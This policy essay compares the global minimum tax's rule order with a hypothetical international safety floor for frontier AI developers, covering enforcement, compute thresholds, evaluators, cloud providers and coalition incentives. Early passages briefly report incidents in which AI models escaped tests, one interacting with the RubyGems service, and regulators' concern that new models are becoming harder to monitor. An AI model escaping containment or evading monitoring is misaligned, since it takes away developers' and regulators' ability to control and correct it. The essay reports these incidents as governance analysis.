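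In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escapes, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

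In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research.

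The companies may have another defence, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. An incident in May, when OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software, also came before the Commission had that power. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report on the May incident, as the Act required.

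The missing report points to a practical weakness in the AI Office's oversight, which relies heavily on developers to say when something has gone wrong. A port state, by contrast, can send an inspector on board. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers asked the EU to develop its own ways of checking what developers declare, such as evaluation results and computing power.

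Independent checks require staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but should get more political backing, money and expertise.

The EU has also used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Act into X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. As in Italy, regulators moved fastest where the harm was visible in the product.

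The developers' own government did block access to frontier models. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. So the home state, as well as the deployment-market state, can stop customers in that market from using a developer's models.

### What these laws lack compared with the tax

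Under the tax rules, a state charges only the tax that other states have left uncollected. None of the AI laws contains a similar calculation. The AI Office applies all of the EU's law to a developer regardless of what California already requires, and New York and South Korea likewise apply all of theirs.

The AI laws also set no order in which states act. Suppose a Californian developer fails to report a serious incident with a model it sells in New York, Germany and South Korea. All the authorities could act against it without waiting for one another. Each could also leave the case to the others, and if California does nothing, no rule assigns the case to a particular state.

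This overlap burdens developers less than double taxation would. A group that pays €60 million twice loses €120 million, but a developer can often run one safety test and send the results to several regulators. CSIS finds that the main laws have converged on the same core measures, so developers can reuse much of their compliance work. They have more work to do when the details differ, for example when one law requires incident reports within 72 hours and another sets a different deadline and defines incidents differently.

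#### Clauses that recognise other rules

A few provisions let compliance with one set of rules count under another. The AI Act's 2026 amendments allow the Commission to limit some duties for high-risk AI in products where EU product law already gives equivalent or better protection. This resembles the switch-off in the tax rules, which also requires equivalence. But the amendment covers only other EU laws and does not apply to general-purpose models.

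Another provision of the Act lets testing bodies from outside the EU certify high-risk AI if their country has an agreement with the EU. These bodies still have to apply the EU's standards.

For general-purpose models, the closest the EU comes to recognising foreign rules is letting developers comply by adequate means other than the code of practice. A developer could presumably submit the safety framework it publishes under Californian law as part of its evidence. The Commission would then judge whether the developer's measures were good enough for the EU, without having to decide whether California's law was equivalent or properly enforced.

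California's law contains the closest parallel to the tax switch-off, though it covers only incident reporting. A California office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and California treats it as having met the state's reporting duty.

No such clause connects the EU's duties to American law, so the home state's incentives differ. A low-tax state that adopts a domestic top-up tax collects revenue that would otherwise go to other states, at no extra cost to the multinational group. If Congress passed a strict safety law, the United States would gain no revenue from the EU, and OpenAI would still owe the AI Office the same reports and evaluations for every model it sells in Europe.

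## A rule order for a frontier AI safety floor

A safety floor could coordinate the home state's law with foreign law much as the tax rules do. States would agree on who enforces the floor first, and those later in the order would not enforce it if an earlier state already did. No governments have agreed on such an order for AI, so the design below is hypothetical. Several of its other parts come from published proposals for governing AI, which are named where they appear.

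### Who acts first

| Turn | Tax rule it copies | State that acts | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Domestic top-up tax | The developer's home state | Inspect the laboratory, order tests, stop training |
| Second | IIR | The state of a foreign parent company, or a state that controls computing the developer needs | Give orders to the parent, or withhold the computing |
| Last | UTPR | Deployment-market states | Set conditions for selling to their customers |

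The home state goes first because its officials can visit the laboratory and order a test before training ends. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason, which has no equivalent in tax. An inspector who learns enough to judge a frontier model may also learn how to build one, so the paper would leave each company's inspection to its own government. The home state therefore has a reason to act even though it collects no revenue, because if other states recognise its regime, their regulators have less reason to ask for its companies' secrets.

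The state where a foreign parent company is based comes next. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet. If Britain did not apply the floor, the United States could order Alphabet to make its subsidiary run the missing tests. A state that hosts the data centres where a foreign developer trains its models has less authority, because it can only threaten to cut off the developer's access to them. If both kinds of state could act, the parent's state should probably go first, since it can order the missing work.

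In tax, profit often arises in one country while the parent company is in another, but in frontier AI the same state often has the first two claims. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with no foreign parent, and they rely heavily on American data centres and chips. If the United States refuses to apply the floor, few other states have leverage over these companies before their models go on sale. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that chipmakers need, but withholding those machines would harm the whole chip industry to put pressure on one or two developers.

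A home state that refuses to adopt the safety floor is therefore like a headquarters state where profit is taxed below the minimum. Normally only the UTPR reaches that profit, and the prospect of other states collecting the tax gives the headquarters state a reason to collect it itself. A safety floor offers the home state no revenue, so the market states must instead put pressure on the developer, which can meet the floor without waiting for its government to require it.

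### Which developers the floor covers

The minimum tax applies to groups above a revenue threshold, and auditors check their revenue. Most AI laws instead set a threshold for the number of computing operations used to train a model. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators rely on developers to report this number and have no independent technical way to verify it.

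| Law or proposal | Training operations | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU, basic duties | 10^23 | None |
| EU, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 | The AI Office can also designate smaller models |
| Trager and colleagues' example | 10^24 | Regulators would adjust the number over time |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
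| California and New York laws, Massachusetts bill | 10^26 | Developer's revenue of about $500 million or more |
| Michigan bill | None | More than $5 million of computing for the model, and more than $100 million for all the developer's models over 12 months |

A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover about six times as many models as a threshold of 10^26. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 counted three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three above 10^26 were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

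The higher threshold also misses some of the most capable models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. McCandlish expected a 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

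backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models may have used more. The worry is still reasonable. If better algorithms let developers build the same model with fewer operations, a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models every year.

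A low threshold has a drawback too. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, warned on 30 November that a threshold of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations. Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that this figure was far too high for most Claude models, but the concern about small companies does not depend on that figure.

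Anthropic (2026) deals with that concern by combining the lower threshold with tests of revenue and spending. This spares small companies, but it also exempts any that find a cheap way to train a dangerous model. A power like the EU's to designate smaller models would close that gap. California considered and dropped a weaker provision, under which its attorney general would have reported such developers to the legislature and waited for a new law.

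Another possibility is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs set their own limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without crossing a limit on loss.

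The best available test for a floor that many states apply together is probably 10^25 operations plus a revenue or spending condition, with a power to designate other models based on what they can do. The states would have to share that power, because if M designated a model and N did not, the developer could keep selling it in N without meeting the floor.

### Measuring the shortfall

Under the tax rules, every state can calculate the same shortfall from a group's accounts. Safety has no common unit of measurement. A developer may test its models thoroughly but protect them badly, and spending more on tests does not make the models harder to steal. A safety floor would therefore need a separate check for each duty.

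The states would also have to decide whether to assess the home state's law or the developer's conduct. The tax rules are based on what a group actually pays, whatever the local law requires. The equivalent for AI is to assess the developer's conduct. A developer that met the safety floor would then have no shortfall, even if its home state's law didn't require it to meet the floor.

Anthropic's proposal contains a test of this kind, written mainly for the US government. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models would publish a review of it. A government agency could act in four situations:

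- the developer has not published the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was not qualified or independent enough
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

Foreign regulators could check the first three without knowing how the developer built the model. Only the last requires a judgement about danger, and the agency would rely on the published assessments for that instead of making its own. This limits political abuse, but it makes the choice of evaluator crucial. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that governments rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign them at random from among the best.

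### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify a jurisdiction if its laws met international standards and its regulators could reliably enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

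Civil aviation is the model for this. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines but cannot punish a country that fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the UN agency's standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from the United States. Other large markets have similar policies, so a country whose airlines want to fly to those markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

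To be certified, a state might have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Companies would submit their plans, including the intended training data and hardware, before they built a model. The scheme would therefore cover the sale of models and also their training, where the EU's powers are in doubt.

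Certifying states saves work because market states can rely on one judgement about H instead of examining every developer there. It also lets H's government keep control of sensitive information. But if H fails certification, careful and careless developers alike lose their foreign customers. A careful developer then has a reason to lobby H for a better law, but the only way it can restore its access by itself is to move.

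The hypothetical order could combine the two approaches. If H has a recognised regime, its developers can sell in M and N without further checks. If H has none, each developer can still qualify by showing that it meets the floor. The EU's carbon charge similarly lets a foreign steelworks avoid the default values by providing verified emissions data.

The proposed ban on imports is much broader than a ban on unsafe models. It could apply to a car designed with the help of an uncertified model, and a customs officer could not tell by looking at the car. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods. A first version of the floor would be easier to enforce if it covered only access to the models.

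#### Making enforcement a condition of membership

In a stronger version of the proposal, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Members would then enforce the restrictions by default and would need a collective decision to stop, whereas international agreements usually leave each member hoping that another will confront the offender.

The tax rules contain no such condition, so Switzerland and Singapore can collect top-up taxes without a UTPR. Under the stronger AI scheme, a state that regulated its own developers but kept buying from uncertified ones would lose its certificate.

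Trager and colleagues admit that this strength could make the agreement brittle. If one important market left, others might follow, and members might have to fall back on voluntary restrictions or give up the agreement. The American exemption from the UTPR shows how much one departure can matter, though the rest of the minimum tax survived.

The evidence from other fields is encouraging but limited. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but much of the improvement must have come from better aircraft. The share of countries complying with international recommendations against money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This rise shows that states change their laws under pressure, but it doesn't measure how much less money criminals launder.

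Trade law would probably permit the restrictions if states designed them carefully. World Trade Organization rules allow measures to protect life, health and essential security. Trager and colleagues expect that a state might have to show that its restriction reduces the risk and that no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. An agreed international standard would help by making the restriction look less like protection for local companies.

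### Recognition and the switch-off

A system that lets H act first needs a way to decide whether H has acted. The OECD's fast track mostly accepts what states say about their own rules, which is tolerable in tax because a mistake usually means some lost revenue. If states wrongly trust a safety regime, a developer may release a dangerous model or have one stolen before anyone corrects the mistake. Reviewers should therefore examine how H enforces its law before other states suspend their own checks.

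Loss of recognition should also take effect faster than it does in tax. A developer could fairly ask for time to adjust the models it already sells, but market states would have little reason to let it release a new model under a regime that had just lost recognition.

The switch-off could apply to each duty separately. Suppose H requires and enforces proper testing but has no rules against model theft. M and N would accept H's test results and check only how the developer protects its models. H could then gain recognition gradually, and the developer would not have to repeat tests.

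Some duties should always apply. M and N need to know about serious incidents even when H has a good regime, just as tax offices receive a standard return even when no top-up tax is due. They also need enough information to notice if H stops enforcing its law. H could share results and withhold technical methods, though Trager and colleagues expect states will sometimes refuse to share information that regulators elsewhere need.

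The United States has no federal regime that would clearly qualify. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws, so an international system would need a rule on whether to recognize a state's law for developers in that state.

Congress may produce a stronger candidate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. If a bill like this passed and the regulator used its powers, market states would have good grounds to switch off most of their own checks.

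### Dividing the work among market states

The UTPR formula divides money, but under a safety floor M and N would mainly divide work and expense, as port states do with ship inspections. Most of the work is an evaluation that only one team needs to do, and many smaller countries could not staff their own team.

One solution is for the largest participating market to lead each case while the others share the cost in proportion to the developer's sales:

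State's share = developer's sales in the state ÷ developer's sales in all participating states

If the developer sells 500 a year in M and 300 in N, M pays 62.5% of the evaluation's cost and N pays 37.5%. This formula is hypothetical, but published proposals contain related ideas. Trager and colleagues propose an organization that could monitor companies for states that ask it to. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests that coalitions of states recognize one another's audits.

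Under the tax rules, M can claim N's share of the top-up tax if N has no UTPR. But if N does not join the safety floor, M can close only its own market, and the developer keeps its customers in N. Each state that stays out therefore weakens the threat of exclusion, however carefully the others divide enforcement.

### A levy or conditional access

Suppose meeting the floor would cost a developer 100 a year. Its home state, H, requires measures that cost 40, and the developer does nothing more, so the shortfall is 60. States M and N want to act on the shortfall. The developer earns profits of 50 in M and 30 in N, before any extra spending on safety.

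A direct copy of the UTPR would charge the developer 60, divided between M and N in proportion to sales. M would receive 37.5 and N 22.5. The developer would pay 100 in all, as much as if it had met the floor, so it would gain nothing from H's weak law. In tax, this would count as success because the purpose was to make the group pay.

But the model would be as unsafe as before. The developer would still be spending 40 on safety, and the other 60 would have gone to the governments of M and N. Neither government could use that money to run a test inside the developer's laboratory. They could spend it on defences such as better cybersecurity, which would help, but receiving it would also give them a financial reason to leave the shortfall in place.

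H could make matters worse by copying the domestic top-up tax. If H charged the developer 60 and M and N gave credit for the payment, M and N would collect nothing. H would then have its own reason to adopt the levy, and the floor would be self-enforcing, as supporters of the minimum tax intended, even though no one had made the model any safer.

The result depends on how the levy changes when the developer improves.

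| Measure | Developer's cheapest response | Its cost | Shortfall left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spend 40 on safety | 40 | 60 |
| Fixed levy of 60 | Spend 40 and pay 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Levy equal to the shortfall | Pay 60 or spend 60 more on safety | 100 | 60 or 0 |
| Levy of 1.5 times the shortfall | Meet the floor | 100 | 0 |
| Access to M and N only for developers that meet the floor | Meet the floor | 100 | 0 |
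| The same condition in M alone | Leave M and lose a profit of 50 | 90 | 60 |

With a fixed levy, extra safety work saves the developer nothing. If the levy equals the shortfall, a developer with a shortfall of 60 would spend 60 on either the work or the levy, so it has no financial reason to prefer one over the other. A levy of 1.5 times the shortfall would cost 90, so doing the work would be cheaper.

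Christoph proposes that developers buy permits for the computing they use in high-stakes training, within an overall cap, and need fewer permits for the same computing if independent evaluations find stronger safeguards. The proposal differs from a levy by market states because a regulator would apply it to training. But it shows that a financial charge can reward safety if the amount depends on what the developer does.

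A higher levy has two weaknesses. Regulators have to know how far the developer falls short, so they need the same evidence as for conditional access. They must also set the levy above everything the developer gains by skipping the tests, which may be much more than the price of the tests. If a safety test delays a release by three months and the developer loses 200 in profit to a rival, a levy of 90 is too small to make waiting worthwhile.

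With conditional access, M and N do not have to put a price on the shortfall. The developer can meet the floor for another 60 or lose 80 in profit, so it meets the floor. Customers in H and every other country benefit too, unless the developer keeps a less safe version for them. If M acts alone, the developer would lose only 50 by leaving, which is less than the 60 it would spend to meet the floor, so it leaves. M's residents then lose the product but remain exposed to any attack or accident the model causes from abroad.

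Closing a market is also a harsh response to a small failure. Anthropic lists fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, and restrictions on existing models in extreme cases. Market states could fine developers for late reports and reserve conditional access for duties whose neglect could lead to catastrophe. The threat of closing the market would then stay credible, since few governments would shut off a widely used product over a late report.

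#### A condition on the developer

The condition could apply to each model sold in M or to the developer as a whole. If it applies to each model, as in the EU's law, the developer can keep an unsafe model out of M and sell a safer one there.

If it applies to the developer, M would ask for evidence about every covered model, including those the developer does not sell in M. Anthropic's proposed risk reports would include internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones a company sells. M could require such a report before allowing the developer's next release.

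This would make the floor more like the UTPR and probably provoke the same complaint, that M is acting beyond its territory. M could answer somewhat better than a tax office can, because a dangerous model can harm M's residents even if nobody in M buys it.

### Cloud providers and the point of sale

Governments need someone within their jurisdiction who can carry out these measures. Cloud companies, which rent computing to other businesses, are one possibility. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies could help protect models, keep records of large customers, check some of what those customers report, and cut off those that break the rules.

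A cloud company can tell a regulator roughly how much computing a customer used and whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. It already collects much of this information for billing. It cannot currently tell which safety tests the customer ran unless it sees the customer's code and data. Cloud records could therefore help show whether a model crosses the floor's threshold, but most of the evidence about the shortfall would have to come from elsewhere.

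Ansari rates billing records as usable now. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Chips that count operations and resist tampering would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

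Computing is the most useful point of enforcement for the states with the second claim, because it lets them act before a model exists. Suppose a developer in H rents a data centre in state C to train a model. C could require the data centre to refuse the job until the developer showed that it met the floor. Trager and colleagues would similarly forbid data centres to serve unlicensed developers. If C acted alone, the developer could rent elsewhere, which is why Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on several countries adopting it.

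Some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the company that owns them. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to computing that a company provides to itself, so a developer could not avoid the rules by calling the work internal. But then the regulator relies on the developer's own records again, and if the data centre is in H, the holdout government may not let anyone check them.

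Countries where a model is deployed can act at the point of sale even if every data centre is abroad. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and that developers commonly charge for. The country where the customer is billed would receive the tax, wherever the computers were. On a $1 bill at a 10% rate, the developer would owe $0.10. The cloud company would count the tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government.

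Their tax is meant to replace revenue that governments may lose as AI takes over paid work, and to share the gains with countries that have no AI companies of their own. It could do both well, but as a safety measure it would resemble the fixed levy in the example, because careful and careless developers would owe the same tax on the same sales. M could charge careless developers a higher rate, but it would first have to identify them.

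The point of sale is also a natural place to apply conditional access. M could forbid a developer without clearance to take payment from customers in M, and require local cloud companies to stop offering the developer's models. Some people would get around the ban with foreign accounts, but that would be harder and riskier for large businesses, which are likely to provide much of the revenue that gives developers a reason to seek clearance.

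Neither approach works well for models that people can download and run on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues identify these models as a major problem for their tax, since people who run them need not buy tokens from anyone. They suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and ways to monitor how owners use the chips. The problem is harder for a safety floor because a developer cannot take back copies of a model it has published. M can threaten to exclude the developer's next model, but a developer that gives its models away and earns nothing in M has little to lose.

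## Whether deployment-market states would enforce the floor

A state that applies the UTPR keeps the tax it collects, but enforcing a safety floor brings in no revenue. If the developer complies, the model becomes safer for every country, including those that did not enforce the floor. If the developer leaves the enforcing state's market instead, only that state loses the model.

| | Tax backstop | AI safety floor |
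|---|---|---|
| Gain for the state that acts | Its share of the top-up tax | Less danger to its residents |
| Gain for other states | Little or none | The same reduction in danger |
| Possible losses | Some of the group's investment, retaliation | The model, retaliation |
| Effect if another state stays out | More tax to collect | Less pressure on the developer |

Cui's one exception, for a headquarters state that undertaxes profit at home, has no parallel here, because a safety floor moves no revenue.

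### When enforcement is worthwhile

A simple condition, original to this comparison and not taken from the literature, brings these gains and losses together. A state should enforce the floor if:

qB > (1 − q)A + R

Here q is the chance that the developer complies, B is what the state gains if the developer complies, A is the value of access to the model, and R is the harm from retaliation by the developer's home state. The state loses A only if the developer leaves, but it may suffer R either way.

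Solving for q gives q > (A + R) ÷ (A + B). Suppose B is 10, A is 30 and R is 2. The state should then act only if the chance of compliance is above 32 ÷ 40, or 0.8. If R is as large as B, the state should not act even when it is certain the developer will comply.

The condition treats a developer's departure as permanent, which probably exaggerates the risk to the state. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 but restored access about a month later. A developer may also stay in the market and fight the rule in court.

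#### How a coalition changes the terms

The chance of compliance, q, depends on what the developer would lose by leaving. In the earlier example, the developer earned a profit of 50 in M and 30 in N, and meeting the floor cost it 60. In practice, M would not know that cost. Suppose M knows only that it is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100. Then q is 0.5 if M acts alone and 0.8 if N joins. If a third state, O, where the developer earns 15, also joins, q rises to 0.95.

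For simplicity, suppose B is 10 and A is 30 for each state, and the states that enforce the floor split a retaliation cost of 2 equally.

| States that enforce | Chance of compliance | Expected result for each of them | Expected result for each state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.5 | −12 | 5 |
| M and N | 0.8 | 1 | 8 |
| M, N and O | 0.95 | 7.3 | – |

M would not enforce the floor alone. If N understands this, it should join, because otherwise no one will enforce the floor and N will gain nothing. But once M and N have committed, O can expect a payoff of 8 if it stays out and 7.3 if it joins. If O stays out, M and N each lose 6.3.

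M and N could pay O to join or, as Trager and colleagues propose, make enforcement a condition of membership, so that O would lose trade by staying out.

A coalition can also change the other terms. If M acts alone, a company there may still be able to use the model through a subsidiary in N. It can't do this once N joins, so A may be higher in a coalition. B stays the same for each member if the coalition asks for the same safety measures, but a coalition can ask for more because its market is larger. R is harder to predict. A bloc is a less attractive target because it can retaliate too, but the home state can also single out one member.

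### The power of states that use AI

In a post on an Oxford law faculty blog, Hacker and colleagues give reasons to think that "deployer states" have more power than this arithmetic suggests. Deployer states are countries whose businesses adapt foreign models for their own purposes, and nearly every country is one.

Local regulators can reach a bank that builds a service on a foreign model. Because there are many such businesses, they find it harder to unite in favour of lax enforcement, and those that obey the rules have a reason to report competitors that do not. Regulators also have a better chance of hiring people who understand how to adapt a model than people who can build one. All of this depends on the local market staying competitive.

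Local rules can affect the developer indirectly, because businesses that deploy models want safer products and want someone to share the liability. If M made the bank liable for harm from a model that hadn't been properly safety-tested, the bank would ask the developer for test results before buying it.

Developers have good reason to listen to such customers. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Businesses that spend this much usually have lawyers, as well as assets a regulator can seize.

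But a bank can only ask for a test report. It cannot inspect the laboratory or find out whether the developer has a more dangerous model that it does not sell. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot deal with every risk, and that only a few "regulatory oligarchs" have enough power to enforce their own laws on developers abroad.

Their remedy, joint work on technical standards, is open to small countries because many standards bodies give each national member one vote. Under the AI Act, companies that follow recognised standards are presumed to comply, so a small country could help write rules that the EU then enforces. This is a realistic way to influence what the floor requires, but it does not help if no large market is willing to enforce the floor.

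States can also buy AI services jointly and require safety evidence in the contract, without passing a law or accusing anyone of breaking one. But the developer would risk losing only that contract, and could keep its private customers in those countries.

### What a developer would lose by leaving

Anthropic's IPO filing gives some idea of how much foreign markets matter to a leading developer. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its total revenue that year at $4.6 billion, so foreign customers paid about $1.5 billion.

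The amount has since become much larger. Anthropic's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the foreign share stayed at a third, customers abroad paid about $5.7 billion that quarter.

No company would give up that third lightly, but it covers every country except the United States. The EU accounts for only part of it, and a medium-sized country might account for a few per cent. The figures therefore support the argument for a coalition much better than the argument for a single state acting alone.

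Anthropic's fixed costs add to the pressure. Deutscher describes plans to spend $518 billion on computing over ten years, 80% of it under contracts that the company cannot cancel or must pay even if it does not use the computers. By the autumn its commitments had reached about $895 billion. If the company lost a large market, it would still owe most of this money.

On the other hand, computing capacity is scarce. According to Sacra, Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. While demand exceeds capacity, a developer that leaves Europe can use the same computers to serve customers elsewhere, so it loses less than the full value of its European sales. This could change quickly if the data centres now under construction produce a surplus.

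Market states can also put pressure on the companies that distribute a developer's models. Amazon, Google and other distributors accounted for about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025. These companies have large businesses in Europe, so they would probably obey an order to stop offering a model there even if its developer did not.

A fine is much less likely than exclusion to drive a developer away. The AI Office's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would have been about $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, less than a tenth of its foreign sales. The EU can therefore impose a fine without much risk of losing the model. But because the fine is so small relative to sales, a developer might pay it and skip the safety work if that work were expensive enough.

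### How often Europe has gone without

Developers have sometimes kept models out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States.

Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model on a common index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could build the model into their own products from the start.

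Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. It has a large advertising business and earned little directly from its models, so European customers for AI models may have mattered less to Meta than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation, counting the EU and Britain separately. Most of these involved data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. The EU and Britain have similar privacy laws, but the EU enforced its law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Clear guidance may therefore reduce the risk of losing access as much as a weaker law would.

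The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. It had little chance of finding any, because the duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Delays became less common over time, and the companies withheld no publicly released model from the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026.

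This record suggests that developers usually adapt to European law, which would make q fairly high. But adapting to privacy law often means changing a consent form or a product's settings. Developers have not yet shown how they would respond to a rule that made them postpone a release worldwide.

#### The next-best model

A state that excludes one developer loses only the difference in value between that developer's model and the best remaining one. Suppose M values access to the model at 30 and a rival could provide 25 of that. A then falls to 5, and with B at 10 and R at 2, M needs only a 47% chance of compliance to justify acting. Rivals also make compliance more likely, because a developer that leaves may not get its customers back. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out.

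Europe had some experience of this in spring 2026. Anthropic had given its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected organisations, and EU authorities were not among the first to get it. But Europeans could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It succeeded 71.4% of the time on expert-level cybersecurity tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*.

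*Dependence Day?*, a paper by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council on AI, notes that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring significant productivity gains at this stage. This is another reason not to overestimate A. A country that has to use last year's model for a few months may lose little, at least outside fields such as cyberdefence, where an attacker may have the newer one.

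Rivals provide this protection only if they meet the floor themselves. If none of the leading developers does, M has to exclude all of them or treat them unequally. Excluding a developer may also push its customers towards a less safe model. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. If M excluded a developer with mediocre safeguards and its customers moved to a downloaded model with none, enforcing the floor would have made M's residents worse off.

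### American pressure on foreign digital rules

The threat of retaliation that won US groups their tax exemption was part of a wider campaign. In February 2025 a White House memorandum ordered a review of foreign taxes on digital services. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) noted that the review would also cover two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the second of which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors.

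The main US legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The first Trump administration used it against digital taxes and then reached settlements without imposing tariffs.

The EU kept enforcing its laws. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. A new American warning followed the fine, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named companies that had benefited from access to the American market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral among them.

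Retaliation against Mistral could make access to American models more valuable to Europe, because Mistral is one of the few European alternatives. If it lost its American customers, it would have less money to develop new models, and Europe would depend more on the developers it was trying to regulate.

The day before USTR's warning, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the bloc would "protect our tech sovereignty", according to TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*. But in April 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US and the Commission were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that favours a tougher American response, quotes the remark.

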